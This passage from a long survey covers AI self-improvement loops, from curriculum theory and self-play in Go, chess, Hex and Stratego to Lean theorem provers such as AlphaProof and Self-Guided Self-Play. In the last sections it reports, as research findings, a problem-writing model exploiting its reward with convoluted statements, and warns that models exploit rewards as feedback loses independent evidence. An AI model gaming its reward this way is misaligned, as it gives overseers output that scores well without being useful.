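This is why training on easier problems can take a loop past the limit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the base model could not solve the hard task at all, but ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded once the researchers mixed easier examples into the training data. These examples had to be the right difficulty. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher instead gives targeted help on a few problems near the edge of the model's ability, and reinforcement learning then builds on the first successes. This also moves the limit, but the teacher's help comes from outside the loop.

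Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, worked out when such a loop is certain to improve. The loop is the familiar one of sampling, filtering and training, with n questions per round. If V is the share of questions that the model gets right, then with high probability, and leaving out a small correction,

V after the round ≥ 1 − γ − b/√V

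The term γ is the share of questions on which the model may lag far behind its average. The constant b is proportional to 1/√n, so asking more questions makes it smaller. The square root of V appears because a better model produces more correct answers to train on, and estimates from more data have smaller errors.

If γ = 0 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 5% is guaranteed at least 55% after one round, 87% after two and 89% after three, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts at 1% is guaranteed nothing, because 0.1/√0.01 is already 1. The theory therefore predicts both a minimum starting point and a plateau, and a larger budget improves both. With four times as many questions, b halves, the minimum starting point falls from about 1% to about 0.25%, and the guarantee levels off near 95%.

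Liu, Dong and colleagues also prove that moving from easy questions to hard ones can give a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture, provided the levels differ moderately in difficulty and the sample budget is large enough. But they assume that the model has some chance of success on every question, and that its success rate on each question isn't far below its average, except on the share γ of questions. A model that succeeds on every easy question and on none of the hard ones breaks the second assumption, unless γ is large enough to cover all the hard questions. So the theory cannot show that progress on easy questions will carry over to a hard one. It also takes the supply of questions as given.

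### When the loop writes its own theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study a loop that supplies its own chain of problems. A solver, which they call the prover, tries to prove theorems, and a proposer, the conjecturer, suggests new ones. They picture all theorems as points in a graph. An edge joins two theorems if every prover of the kind under study has a similar chance of proving either. Each round has three steps:

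1. The prover trains on theorems with known proofs until it succeeds on nearly all of them with a probability of at least p.
2. The conjecturer moves from each of these theorems to a random neighbour.
3. The prover attempts the neighbours, and a proof checker confirms any correct proofs, which become training data for the next round.

By assumption, success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2. A prover that succeeds on one theorem with probability p therefore succeeds on its neighbours with probability at least p/2, and will find a proof in a modest number of attempts. Training then raises the rate on the neighbours to p, and the conjecturer can take another step.

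The growth rate of the set of proved theorems depends on the graph. Chen and Li require that at least a fixed share, 1/κ, of the connections from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. An endlessly branching tree in which each theorem has three neighbours meets this condition with κ = 3, because more than a third of any finite group's connections lead out. If training fails on no more than 1% of theorems, their formula guarantees growth of about 10% per round, or more than ten-thousandfold over 100 rounds.

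Their example of neighbouring theorems comes from cryptography and shows what happens when the condition fails. Each theorem asks for the exponent a that satisfies g^a = h in a fixed cyclic group. Multiplying h by g raises the exponent by one, so a prover that can solve one instance can also solve the next. But the theorems form a ring, so a stretch of a thousand solved instances borders only two unsolved ones, and the conjecturer can reach at most two new instances per round. Although each step is easy, the loop would take astronomically long to cover a ring of the size used in cryptography.

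Real mathematics may be more like a set of dense clusters with few links between them. A random conjecturer can then spend a long time inside one cluster, for example producing more and more complicated arithmetic. The number of proved theorems would grow, but the range of ideas behind them would hardly change. Designers of real theorem-proving loops have met a similar problem. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to other clusters, and prove that it explores faster on one special family of clustered graphs.

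Chen and Li assume that the same class of provers can learn each new set of theorems to the same accuracy from the same number of examples. This is possible if the theorems share a method, just as one short program can add any two numbers. But if new sets need new ideas, a network of fixed size might not have the capacity to learn them all. Their theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, so it isn't evidence that a fixed-size network would keep improving.

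### Can a closed system create information?

A more general objection to all of these loops rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A model's outputs come from its weights and some random numbers, so training on those outputs cannot teach the model anything about the world that its weights didn't already contain.

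The objection is correct for facts. A model can't learn who won yesterday's election through self-play, and the trivia results from Song and colleagues fit this. But the objection measures information as if the reader had unlimited time to compute. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine who wins from every position under perfect play, so AlphaGo Zero's games added no information in the inequality's sense. Yet nobody can find good moves just by reading the rules. The program had to work out some of their consequences, and training stored these in a form it could use within a fraction of a second. Mathematical theorems likewise follow from the axioms but still have to be worked out. Huang and colleagues explain sharpening in the same way, as a computational gain that requires no new information.

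Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept that computation can create information that a limited learner can use, but doubt that a closed loop can do so indefinitely. Whether data is learnable depends partly on the model, because a model learns nothing from problems that are too easy and can't tell problems that are too hard from noise. They argue that lasting progress needs outside information and a growing capacity to learn. They define capacity as the computation a model can use, which includes thinking time as well as size, so even if they are right, a cap on parameters alone would not necessarily stop the loop.

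Many loops are not closed, because a verifier that compares answers with a key or runs a program on a real machine brings in outside information. This information comes in slowly, since an accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate the average is 0.29 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002. This is one reason to give a model problems that it solves about half the time, a target that some self-play systems set for their proposers. Go required no outside information because the rules settled every question that mattered, but finding out a drug's side effects or how a new kind of neural network behaves requires experiments.

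### Training on unfiltered output

Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make the model worse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model on the output of the one before, and rare cases were the first to disappear.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose we fit a bell curve to the heights of 100 people, draw 100 artificial heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. A sample of 100 tends to miss the extremes, so the fitted variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by an average of 1% per round. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original. After 500 it is below 1%, and the curve describes a population in which everyone is nearly the same height.

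Keeping some real data preserves most of the variance. If 10 of the 100 heights in every round are fresh measurements of real people, the expected variance stays above 90% of its original value however long the process runs. More general theoretical work, which Liu, Dong and colleagues review, also finds that suitable safeguards can limit the degradation. So replacing real data with generated data risks degradation, but this doesn't show that every use of generated data is harmful.

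Filtering out wrong answers, as STaR does, also helps, but only to the extent that the filter catches them. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that as feedback depends less on independent evidence, errors become correlated and models find ways to exploit the reward.

Even a perfect check for correctness does not preserve variety. If a rare method accounts for 1% of a model's correct solutions, a random training set of 100 of them has a 37% chance of omitting it, and a verifier that checks only the final answer will not restore it.

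## Evidence from games

Researchers have run self-play loops longest, and measured them best, in games. A program can play millions of games against itself, and researchers can then test its strength in matches against people and other programs.

### AlphaGo Zero's matches and ratings

In March 2016, the version of AlphaGo known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of its three-day training run. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

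AlphaGo Zero's network had 20 blocks of layers throughout training, so the self-play loop surpassed the best human players without enlarging the network or using any human examples. Training on human examples produced a weaker player. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves from an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

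Part of the margin over AlphaGo Lee came from people improving the network's design rather than from the loop. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and compared their strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Switching to a newer type of layer added more than 600 points, and merging the separate move and value networks added about 600 more. Limits on network size or self-play would not have prevented these changes.

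A second run used a 40-block network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the resulting program against earlier versions, giving every program five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
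| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui, the European champion |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and had some hand-built Go knowledge. AlphaGo Zero ended up stronger without that help. However, we can't tell from its 40-day run how much the extra self-play helped, because the network was also twice as deep as in the shorter run.

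The last row of the table matters most for the argument about amplification. It gives the rating of the same trained network without search, when it plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. This rating is 2,130 points below the full program's. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the network alone about one win in 210,000 games against the full program. The network alone also rates slightly below AlphaGo Fan and almost 700 points below the program that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength therefore came from the network and the search together. Gwern's description of the final network as superhuman and cheap to run is right only if the network keeps its search, though a few seconds on four chips is still inexpensive.

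Distillation still achieved a great deal. AlphaGo Fan needed a search running on 176 graphics processors to reach its rating. Two years later, a single pass through AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 points of that rating.

### Strong chess without search

Later work on chess shows how much of a search can fit into a network's weights. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program gets one prediction for each legal move and plays the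 move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

A chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on data from Stockfish reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. When all five of its top moves seemed more than 99% certain to win, the program consulted Stockfish, because otherwise it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2,299, while Stockfish, at the setting that had produced the training data, rated 2,711. One round of distillation therefore transferred much of the search's strength but did not close the gap, and Ruoss and colleagues expected a network trained this way to have little chance of doing much better than its teacher.

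The network distilled from Stockfish is evidence that training can store the results of search, but its training wasn't a loop, because it learned once, from an outside teacher, on positions that people had reached. The same tournament included two systems that learned chess by self-play: AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows the same method. When Leela's network evaluated the position after each legal move without searching further, it achieved a rating of 2,418, higher than the distilled network. AlphaZero's network achieved 1,992 on the same test.

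Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained their largest network directly on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Playing its top-ranked move without lookahead, the new network reached a rating of 2,347, slightly better than the network of Ruoss and colleagues, while using about a thirtieth of the computation per move. The student had 243 million parameters and the teacher roughly 100 million, so this result also does not show that a network can absorb the results of its own search without getting larger.

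Monroe and Chalmers also show that parameter count limits strength only loosely. They trained a network of only 6 million parameters that rated 485 points above AlphaZero's move network, which has more than four times as many. The gain came partly from better training data from a larger teacher, and partly from the way the network represents the relation between squares. For a bishop, for example, the squares on its diagonal matter more than the square next to it. At that size, a better representation improved the network's accuracy in predicting moves by 1.8 percentage points over the simplest one, while doubling the number of parameters improved it by about 1.5.

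### Plateaus in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex to study what happens when a self-play loop keeps running on a network of fixed size, which neither Go nor chess shows systematically. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder without changing anything else.

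Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at intervals during training and had them play about 700 million evaluation games against one another. MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones fixed its rating at zero as a reference point. Training all the models took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

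Every run followed roughly the same S-shaped curve. The network played at random for a while, then improved steadily, and finally levelled off. Jones uses the term "compute frontier" for the best rating that any model reached with each amount of training compute. In its rising part, the frontier gains about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which Jones summarises as winning two games out of three (the Elo formula gives 70%). In a very simple model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then also wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex players may similarly be choosing from pools of strategies whose size depends on their compute, but says the match may be a coincidence.

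The figure of 500 points applies to the frontier, where the network gets larger as the budget grows. A developer who can't enlarge the network gets those gains only until that network's curve flattens. After that, another ten times as much self-play adds very little, probably because the network lacks the capacity to learn the better moves that the search still finds.

A fixed network size imposes a ceiling, but the Hex results don't show that this ceiling is tied to human ability. Jones's models never played against people. On these small boards, the best of them matched MoHex and levelled off there because they had reached perfect play. AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network passed the best human players before its training ended. If a regulator froze network sizes, self-play would eventually stop improving the models, but the regulator would have to find out by experiment whether it stopped below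 human level or far above it.

A network on its plateau can still benefit from a longer search during play. The models searched 64 positions per move during training, and Jones tested them with 1 to 512. Strength rose with the size of the search, again along an S-shaped curve. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so if a model needs to search 150 positions per move to reach some rating, a model with ten times the training would need to search only 10. Conversely, ten times as much search is worth about seven times as much training, slightly more than the fivefold in Ord's rule of thumb for language models. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position.

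Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, because search has to solve only the current position while training has to improve play everywhere. The nearly equal tradeoff between the two also matters for rules that limit only training compute. A developer with a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference by searching fifteen times as much on every move.

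The results for different board sizes suggest that fixed hardware would quickly become a limit. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, going from a 9×9 board to 13×13 would take about 2,400 times as much. The compute needed on small boards also accurately predicted the compute needed on larger ones, so a developer could anticipate the limit.

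### Games with hidden information

Stratego is harder than Go, chess and Hex in that the players can't see everything. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in more than 10^33 ways, and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. A player who always makes the move that seems best reveals what its pieces are, so good play requires bluffing. Two copies of a program that learn from each other may also keep switching strategies to beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, without improving. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts but not of the best players.

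Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, passed that level with a program called Ataraxos. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learned from 163 million self-play games in a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and the whole system cost less than $8,000 to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash used about thirty times as many games and cost at least $3 million.

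Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned $100 for every win. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

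Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Ataraxos did not search during its training games, so it learned through self-play without amplification. It played against itself and became more likely to repeat choices that led to wins, with the rules of the game as its only source of feedback. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, Sokota and colleagues at first made large updates and strongly penalised predictable play, then reduced the update size and the penalty together. If they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but then its play became less varied, which left it much less able to learn.

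Ataraxos did use search in its matches. Another network predicts what the hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out possible continuations and adjusts its policy slightly for that one move. This added only 123 points. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the networks without search won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The series against Niemeijer, who was ranked first, was close, at 26–21 with three draws. With search, Ataraxos won a second series against him 31–14 with five draws.

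| System and game | Network alone | With search | Expected score of network against full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | below 0.001% |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 2% |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 4% |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 2,095 | 2,218 | 33% |

The ratings come from separate pools of players, so they can only be compared within a row, and the searches differ in size. In the chess rows, the network plays its top-ranked move. Luck and bluffing shrink the differences in Stratego, and the search that Ataraxos uses can add only a limited amount of strength because it imitates a single step of training. Even so, the share of a system's strength that comes from search clearly varies a lot between games and designs. AlphaGo Zero is at the high end, and not every superhuman system relies on search as heavily.

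Search can make a program play worse. Ataraxos normally limits how far the search may move it from the network's own policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed that limit, its rating fell to 1,733, about 360 points below the network without search. The search had found moves that worked against its own model of an opponent but failed against anyone else. A loop that trained the network on that search's output would have been training it on the moves of a weaker player.

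Another example, after Stratego, is Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map and move in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program that learned the game from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

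### Blind spots that self-play leaves

Niemeijer found no reliable way to beat Ataraxos, but researchers found one for the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play. They kept KataGo unchanged and trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though an amateur could beat the attacker. It steered the game towards a position in which KataGo's stones formed a large ring around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

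Self-play seems to have missed this weakness because copies of KataGo had little reason to build such rings against each other. The program judged familiar positions very well but badly misjudged this type, which had rarely come up in its training.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third replaced the network with one of a different architecture. Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go programs can therefore play far above human level in ordinary games but worse than a prepared human in some positions, even after their developers know about the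 weakness.

A related weakness appears in games small enough for an exact solver to find the right move in any position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. They checked each move against an exact solver. In 60 games of Connect Four, the program matched the solver on 79% of moves but made at least one mistake in every game, usually within the first two moves.

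The contrast was sharper in Chomp. On a square board, the first player can win with a simple rule: leave an L shape with equal arms, then mirror the opponent. In the games that Kong and colleagues recorded on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero found this rule. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where no such simple rule exists, it matched the solver on 61% and 47%, respectively, of the moves that had a right answer, and again played no perfect games.

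Kong and colleagues traced part of the problem to the game results used for training. The final result of a Connect Four game is always correct, but it can be the wrong label for a position in the middle of the game. In 14% of the positions that the solver marked as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent, a copy of the same program, missed the winning reply. The network then learned to rate these lost positions as good. This resembles KataGo's blind spot, in that a mistake looks sound if neither side knows how to punish it.

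The researchers next added the solver's best moves as an extra training target, without changing the size of the search or the network's basic design. The program then played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board, so the network had already been large enough, at least for games from the opening position. It was less reliable from random positions, finding a best move in 29 of 35 cases. On the 9×10 board, 34 of 60 games were perfect, and there were still no perfect games in Connect Four.

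These training runs were short, with 7,000 games for each version of Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. AlphaGo Zero's first run had 700 times as many games as each Chomp run, and Jones's models matched perfect play in Hex. The study therefore leaves open whether self-play could master these games, but it shows that a loop can stall well before it reaches the limit of its network's capacity. Better opponents, more varied starting positions or outside information might end such a plateau, and a developer could supply any of these without adding parameters.

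### What the results depend on

The successes share several features that other kinds of work may lack.

The program has the exact rules of the game, so its search can look ten moves ahead without getting the board position wrong, although it may still misjudge who is winning. A developer would have to supply the rules for each new game.

Games can be simulated very quickly. Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego simulator designed to perform about 10 million board updates per second. The program Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, which would have taken more than 18,000 years if played one at a time at an hour each.

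Each game has a clear result, though getting one in Go took some care. The usual human scoring rules don't give a definite answer if the game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues used a stricter method for training, which a program can apply to any final position.

In self-play, the opponent is always well matched, which keeps wins from becoming too rare to learn from. This is useful but not essential. Sokota and colleagues applied the same methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with no opponent and a maximum score of 25, and averaged 24.65 in the two-player version. Hanabi's graded score partly made up for the lack of an opponent by rewarding partial success. A matched opponent also shares the program's blind spots, a drawback that the Go attacks exposed.

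Finally, game-playing systems are tested on the same game they train on. AlphaGo Zero's network never had to apply what it learned about Go to another field, so its results don't show whether that learning transfers. Sokota and colleagues similarly limit their claims, expecting their work to help with strategic decisions "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

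## Evidence from formal proof and software

Outside games, computers can check results most exactly in mathematics and programming. A proof checker, or a test suite that runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, can therefore score an attempt much as the rules of Go score a game. But neither comes with a supply of problems, and a test suite can pass an incorrect program.

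### What a proof checker settles

Most of the research on formal proof described here uses Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A user proves a theorem by applying tactics, which are small programs that turn the current goal into simpler goals, until no goals remain. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. A training loop can therefore use these proofs without anyone reading them.

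A theorem prover needs a supply of statements to work on because, unlike a Go program, it has no standard starting position or well-matched opponent. Lean checks that a proof is correct, so it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a major theorem. It doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind.

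One way to decide which theorems matter is to see which ones help prove others. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and picking out useful theorems, which it then reuses as lemmas. It found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human-written benchmark problems, so its theorems overlap at least partly with human mathematics. Better-known systems take their problems from people instead.

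### AlphaProof

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A 3-billion-parameter network takes the current goals as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so the search values that position by its hardest part.

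The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. The main training required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced multiple versions of each problem, for a total of around 80 million Lean statements.

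On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right only 60% of the time. These errors did little harm to the training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Every game of Go has a winner, and the option of disproving partly restores that guarantee, since AlphaProof can succeed on false statements too. A scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave it more search on those it had recently failed to solve. The network trained only on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

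This training transferred much of the search's strength into the network. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search.

For problems that AlphaProof still could not solve, Hubert and colleagues ran the training loop again on each one separately. Gemini wrote simpler versions, generalisations and possible lemmas, and the system used the promising ones to generate more, until it had hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original problem. The table shows how the share of problems solved rose with the computation spent on each problem, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition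 for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. The network's size didn't prevent these gains, but limited hardware would have made most of them impractical. The gains were also uneven across subjects. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but a fifth of those in combinatorics.

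At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers each, and AlphaProof ruled out many of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, training for two to three days on each. One was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, though they took far longer than the contestants were allowed.

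That result was the first of its kind, but frontier models have since proved new theorems. Lean also has a leaderboard that tests AI systems on theorems from the research literature, such as John Pardon's 2013 result about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. Hubert and colleagues noted that competition problems draw on a known set of concepts, while research mathematics also requires inventing new ones.

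AlphaProof is good evidence that a loop with an exact verifier can keep improving a network of fixed size, but weaker evidence that such a loop can do without human data. People wrote the original problems, the Mathlib proofs and about 2,500 translations that helped to train the translator, and a separate language model wrote the variants. AlphaProof trained without new human data only in the weakest sense, which is that no person graded the answers.

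### Training the problem-writer

The part of AlphaProof that wrote problem variants did not learn from the prover's progress. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer trains on those of its own statements that the prover could barely prove, so it learns to write harder ones as the prover improves. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration.

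But rewarding a conjecturer for difficulty doesn't ensure its statements are varied or useful. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around particular topics even when the starting statements are diverse. Chen and Li worried about this kind of clustering in their theorem-graph model.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) say they think earlier systems stopped improving because the conjecturer learned to exploit its reward. Over a long run, it wrote statements that were hard for artificial reasons and didn't help the prover learn. To prevent this, their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, directs the conjecturer to write statements that help the prover with particular problems it hasn't solved yet. It also adds a guide that scores those statements.

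All three roles start from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and had already been through reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. The goal is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target not yet solved, the conjecturer writes one related statement that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks them.
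3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out any problem that it solved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The guide scores the new statements, and the conjecturer trains to write more like the best of them.

The conjecturer's reward for a statement is a product:

reward = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve depends on s, the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeeded. It is zero if every attempt failed or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, so its highest value is 0.875, for a statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts.

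The guide gives each statement three marks: relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4), and redundancy (1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions, 0 if not). Then

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes R_guide zero. Suppose the solver proves a statement once in eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4 with no complexity or redundancy. Its reward is 0.875 × 7, or about 6.1. A statement that is just as hard and just as relevant, but whose conclusion strings together several unrelated alternatives, earns nothing. (Before training, the system rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.)

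Late in training, the conjecturer generated a good statement for a target about the lengths of a figure's sides. It was an easier version of the target that assumed the lengths came in a particular order. A proof of the target by cases would need that assumption, so the easier version was a step towards that proof.

### How far the small model got

Bailey and colleagues compared their method with the best of three reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the target problems alone. To estimate where each run would end, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far:

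share solved after C attempts = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid sets when it rises, and B sets how sharply. For Self-Guided Self-Play, the fitted A was 67.1%, about 7 points higher than for reinforcement learning. The method passed reinforcement learning's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts, and Self-Guided Self-Play had solved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts.

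After 6.3 million attempts, or about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model from the same family with 96 times as many parameters, solves in four attempts each. This shows how much a loop can improve a small model, but the comparison favored the small model. By round 200, it had made about 1,600 attempts at each target, had trained between rounds, and got credit for every target it had ever solved. The large model would presumably solve more with 1,600 attempts too. But extra attempts alone don't explain the small model's progress, because the method also beat simply sampling more proofs from the original 7-billion-parameter model.

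Bailey and colleagues scored the small model on the same problems it trained on. The model had no proofs to memorise, and Lean checked each proof it found, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. A mathematician with a fixed list of open problems only needs those problems solved. But the result doesn't show how much the model improved on other problems.

People and other models also shaped the run. The targets come from human-written problems, from school to undergraduate level, that a program had translated into Lean. The team used two other provers to remove easy problems, and used one of these provers and GPT-5 mini to remove statements that looked false. During a long trial run, the researchers read the generated statements, identified flaws and told the guide to mark those flaws down. They then wrote the guide's scoring rules, so its scores partly reflect their own judgment. They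 also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, mainly so that it would give its scores in the right format.

The loop still had a ceiling, since the fitted curve leaves about a third of the targets unsolved however long training continues. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed. Bailey and colleagues used only one network size, so the run can't show how the ceiling would change with a larger network.

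### What happens without the guide

Bailey and colleagues then changed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Version | What changed | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | nothing | 67.1% (fitted ceiling) |
| No guide | reward depends on R_solve alone | 65.5% (fitted ceiling) |
| Frozen conjecturer | conjecturer never trains | fewer than with no guide, more than reinforcement learning |
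| No targets shown | conjecturer writes on any topic, with no guide | no more than reinforcement learning |
| Different solver training | an algorithm called CISPO trains the solver | about the same as CISPO without a conjecturer |

Without the guide, the conjecturer drifted towards convoluted statements. By about 4 million attempts, it was producing many more statements that the solver could learn from, but their conclusions had become long chains of alternatives joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the target problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them, so extra clauses can make a statement confusing without adding any mathematics. The conjecturer earned its reward even as the quality of its statements fell, which is an example of collapse.

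The guide had a modest effect on the final result. Its 1.6-point advantage is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fitted ceilings, which varied by about 1.1 points when the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Most of the 7-point gain over reinforcement learning remained without the guide. But the full method was ahead at every stage of training, and because the drift began late, a longer run might show a wider gap.

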